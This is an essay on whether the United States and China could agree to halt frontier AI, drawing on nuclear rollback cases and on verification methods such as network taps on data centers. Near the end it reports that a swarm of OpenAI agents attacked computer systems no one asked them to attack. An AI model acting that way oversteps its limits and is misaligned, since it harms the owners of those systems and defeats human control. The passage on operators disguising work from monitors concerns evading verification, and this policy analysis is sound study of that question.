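None of the seven states that gave up nuclear weapons or programs was a great power when it did so, and the United States put pressure on most of them. The United States and China lead in AI, and no stronger country can pressure either of them, so each would have to limit itself mainly because the other did too.

Great powers have agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals, but not to give them up. Fujimoto and Benz argue that Washington and Moscow turned to arms control after decades of competition had made both less secure. New START, the last treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Another work in Hatz's review argues that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The United States and China don't yet agree on what the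 equivalent danger from AI would be.

AI also advances faster than diplomats usually negotiate. The talks that followed Ukraine's promise in the Lisbon Protocol took two and a half years. At the rate in the example above, the computing needed for a given capability would fall about 88-fold in that time.

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments toward a slowdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). During the Chinese president's state visit that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But days later President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

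A hotline can help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six American technology companies. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Are Argentina and Brazil the closest parallel?

Of the seven cases, Argentina and Brazil are the closest to what a deal on AI might look like. They were rivals, neither had a bomb, and neither had to give up a useful technology. Each kept its enrichment plant and let the other's inspectors in, roughly as the United States and China would if they inspected each other's data centers. Both could resume their work if the deal failed, so neither had to disarm and then rely on a promise.

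Brazil's compromise with the IAEA let inspectors see the pipes around its centrifuges but not the machines. The network taps that Baker and colleagues describe would similarly monitor the data moving between chips without exposing the model to the other side. But inspectors at Resende could also weigh and measure the uranium, while a network tap would have to detect forbidden work from data that the operator might have disguised.

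The politics are much less similar. Argentina and Brazil worried more about American sanctions than about each other, whereas the United States and China each see the other as their main competitor. Argentina and Brazil also took eleven years to get from their first nuclear accord to ABACC, their joint inspection agency. They had the IAEA to check ABACC's work, but AI has no equivalent body.

The United States and the Soviet Union are a better political parallel, because they were rival great powers that inspected each other's missiles. But they counted weapons with little civilian use and did not try to stop each other's research. An AI agreement would need motives like theirs and the kind of access that Argentina and Brazil allowed, and no nuclear agreement had both.

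### Could governments negotiate a halt?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first. He wants companies to slow down instead, with outside evaluators working inside them. He also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. China might see that combination much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as an offer that keeps the United States ahead.

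People who think a halt is possible can reply that it would only have to stop the next, more dangerous models, not recover those already public. The better nuclear comparison is then with the many states that stopped before they had a bomb. Only South Africa gave up bombs it had built. This favors acting early, although it is hard to say how early it still is. Amodei writes that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors.

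They can also point out that a temporary halt could still be useful, just as nuclear rollback gives other countries time and warning rather than certainty. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two to make models safer could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start with physical checks while engineers develop the other verification methods. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks led rival governments to cooperate quickly. AI may already have had a smaller warning of this kind, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

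These replies are fairly convincing about inspections, but it is less clear that the agreement would hold. A halt would ease the commitment problem in one way, because each country would keep its chips and could resume work if the other cheated. That threat deters cheating only if each country can detect it in time. Inspectors in a nuclear deal may have months or years to detect cheating while a state enriches uranium, builds a weapon and then builds more. A country that secretly trained a much better AI could use it to speed up its own research, so even a short head start might be hard to reverse.

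*Superintelligence Strategy*, one of the works in Hatz's review, suggests that countries could threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from racing for dominance. Iran's case shows the risk of relying on such threats, because inspectors lost track of most of its enriched uranium after the bombing of its nuclear plants. Bombing a data center would destroy the chips inside it, but someone might already have copied the model.
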